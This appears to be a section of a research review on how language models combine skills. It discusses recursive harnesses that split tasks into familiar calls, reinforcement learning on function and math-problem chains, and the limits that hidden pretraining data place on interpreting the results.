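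Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model must see a person in combined statements before it can answer two-hop questions about them directly. Their conclusion is convincing for their models but too strong as a general rule. In the previous section's experiments on artificial facts, reusing layers or copying single facts into a new position let models combine facts they had seen only in isolation. Karmim and colleagues also leave open whether related facts near each other in long natural documents could have the same effect as combined statements. They consider the cause of the gap impossible to diagnose in commercial models, because the companies do not disclose the training data.

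### Making each call familiar

Another approach is to divide the task so that no single call to the model contains an unfamiliar combination. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) argue that language models still combine familiar skills unreliably. They also argue that a *harness*, the program around the model, can break an unfamiliar task into familiar pieces. Zhang had described the idea in a blog post in July 2026.

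In many agent systems, the model rereads the whole history of the task before each action, so its input grows longer and less familiar. Zhang and colleagues use a harness called a Recursive Language Model, which keeps the material outside the model's input. The model writes code that cuts the material into pieces, calls a language model on each piece and combines the results. To count how many of 1,000 questions are about places, it might make 20 calls with 50 questions each. For 10,000 questions it would make 200 calls, but each call would look much the same.

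A model with 30 billion parameters was trained on short tasks, with and without harnesses, and tested on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. The model without a harness often earned a higher reward on the training tasks but did poorly on the longer ones. With the recursive harness, test performance closely followed training performance. When a short program could solve a task, simpler harnesses that ran code also transferred well. When a task required many small judgements about meaning, transfer depended on calls to other models.

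The recursive harness also helped when the subject changed. For example, a model trained to find documents in a similar writing style improved at finding similar mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues explain these results by arguing that each call is "locally in-distribution", but they use the term for inputs that a model can reasonably handle, whether or not similar inputs occurred in training. The explanation is nearly circular if the evidence that a call is in-distribution is that the model handles it well. For one task, however, they checked that the separate judgements were about as accurate in testing as in training.

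Transfer was much weaker on eight harder benchmarks that did not closely resemble the training tasks:

| Average score | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| With recursive harness, no further training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| – after reinforcement learning on short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| – after reinforcement learning on tailored tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| – after supervised finetuning on tailored tasks | not reported | 58.5 |

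The weaker model did no better with the harness and training on short tasks than it did alone. The harness added 15.6 points for the stronger model without training, but about half of this gain came from one benchmark, whose text collection of about 456 million tokens is far too long for the model to read at once.

The tailored tasks produced larger gains, but another language model, Opus 5.5, designed them after seeing separate examples from each benchmark and some of Qwen's attempts. It kept the solution strategy and changed the content. The improvement to 58.5 therefore shows that a model can apply a strategy learned from artificial material to real material, but not that it can find a new strategy for an unfamiliar benchmark.

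Zhang and colleagues measured composition more directly. They took 87 tasks that the finetuned model solved 97.5% of the time and joined them in chains of four, where each correct answer unlocked the next task. If the tasks didn't affect each other, the model should complete about $0.975^4 = 90\%$ of the chains, or more, since it had two attempts at each task. It completed 55.2%. After it was trained further to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the whole system, it completed 77.5%. Suggesting this in the prompt, without the further training, lowered the score to 47.2%. The same further training did not help the original Qwen model, which was much less reliable on the single tasks.

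These experiments trained only open models with about 30 billion parameters. GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, served only as a reference inside the harness, so the results don't show how well the strongest models combine skills without a harness.

An outside test of the July post was inconclusive. Hurley (2026), writing for the company Braintrust, checked whether a trained model would apply a learned way of combining results to tasks that needed a different one. The trained model made this mistake no more often than the original model. However, accuracy on the same 13 pairs of tasks fell by 0.077 (one pair) with one random seed and by 0.462 (six pairs) with another.

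### Learning to combine skills through reinforcement learning

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that a model can itself learn to combine skills. They first taught a language model separate string functions, then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of them. If $f$ reverses a string and $g$ doubles each letter, for instance, $g(f(\text{ab}))$ is "bbaa". The model learned to handle combinations it had not practised, including longer chains than any in this training. The ability also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

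Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on separate functions improved those functions but did not teach the model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical problem solving, models trained with reinforcement learning often scored above 69% on two skills tested separately but usually failed when a problem required both. These negative results are compatible with the positive ones because the successful models had practised some combinations.

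How much prior practice a model needs is less clear. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems helped only if earlier supervised finetuning had included chains of two, even though the model could solve the separate problems without them. *Select and Improve* acknowledges a tension with Yuan's results. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to reward. A model that completes a chain once in 1,000 attempts will usually fail on all of, say, eight attempts and receive no useful feedback. Earlier practice on simpler chains could make successes frequent enough for it to learn from.

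Practising combinations also helps with ordinary mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins problems so that the answer to one supplies a value for the next. A model with 4 billion parameters solved 69% of chains of three after training on pairs, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%.

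A chain of three is both a new combination and a longer task. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) separates these two factors with a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The paper represents each solution as a tree, so $(a+b)\times(c+d)$ has a different shape from $a-(b\times(c+d))$, although both use four numbers. After reinforcement learning, models could produce tree shapes absent from training and use more numbers than before. They learned shallow, balanced trees first and still struggled with trees that were deep on the right.

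Critics argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find, because the original model often does as well when both get many attempts. But allowing many attempts can hide a large improvement. A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 100, so it would look almost the same as a model that succeeds every time. Yuan and colleagues think the critics' result holds only for tasks on which the original model already does fairly well.

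The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Yuan's experiments tested models on longer chains of functions, while Zhang's tested models without a harness on inputs up to 64 times longer. A model could learn to combine functions and still lose track of a very long input. Zhang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, to teach the model how to divide tasks.

Hidden pretraining data limit what either set of experiments can show. Yuan's functions and combinations were artificial, but the language model was probably trained on a great deal of code in which one function uses the output of another. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened a general ability the model already had. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) says that a task can be within a model's reach even if the model has never produced a complete solution, because it may already have the necessary ingredients.

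Comparisons between copies of the same pretrained model are more reliable than single scores. The copies share the same unknown pretraining data, so if reinforcement learning succeeds where next-token training on the same examples fails, the difference must come from the later training. But reinforcement learning might only be better at drawing on combinations the model saw in pretraining. To rule that out, researchers would have to repeat the comparison on a model whose pretraining text they had chosen themselves.
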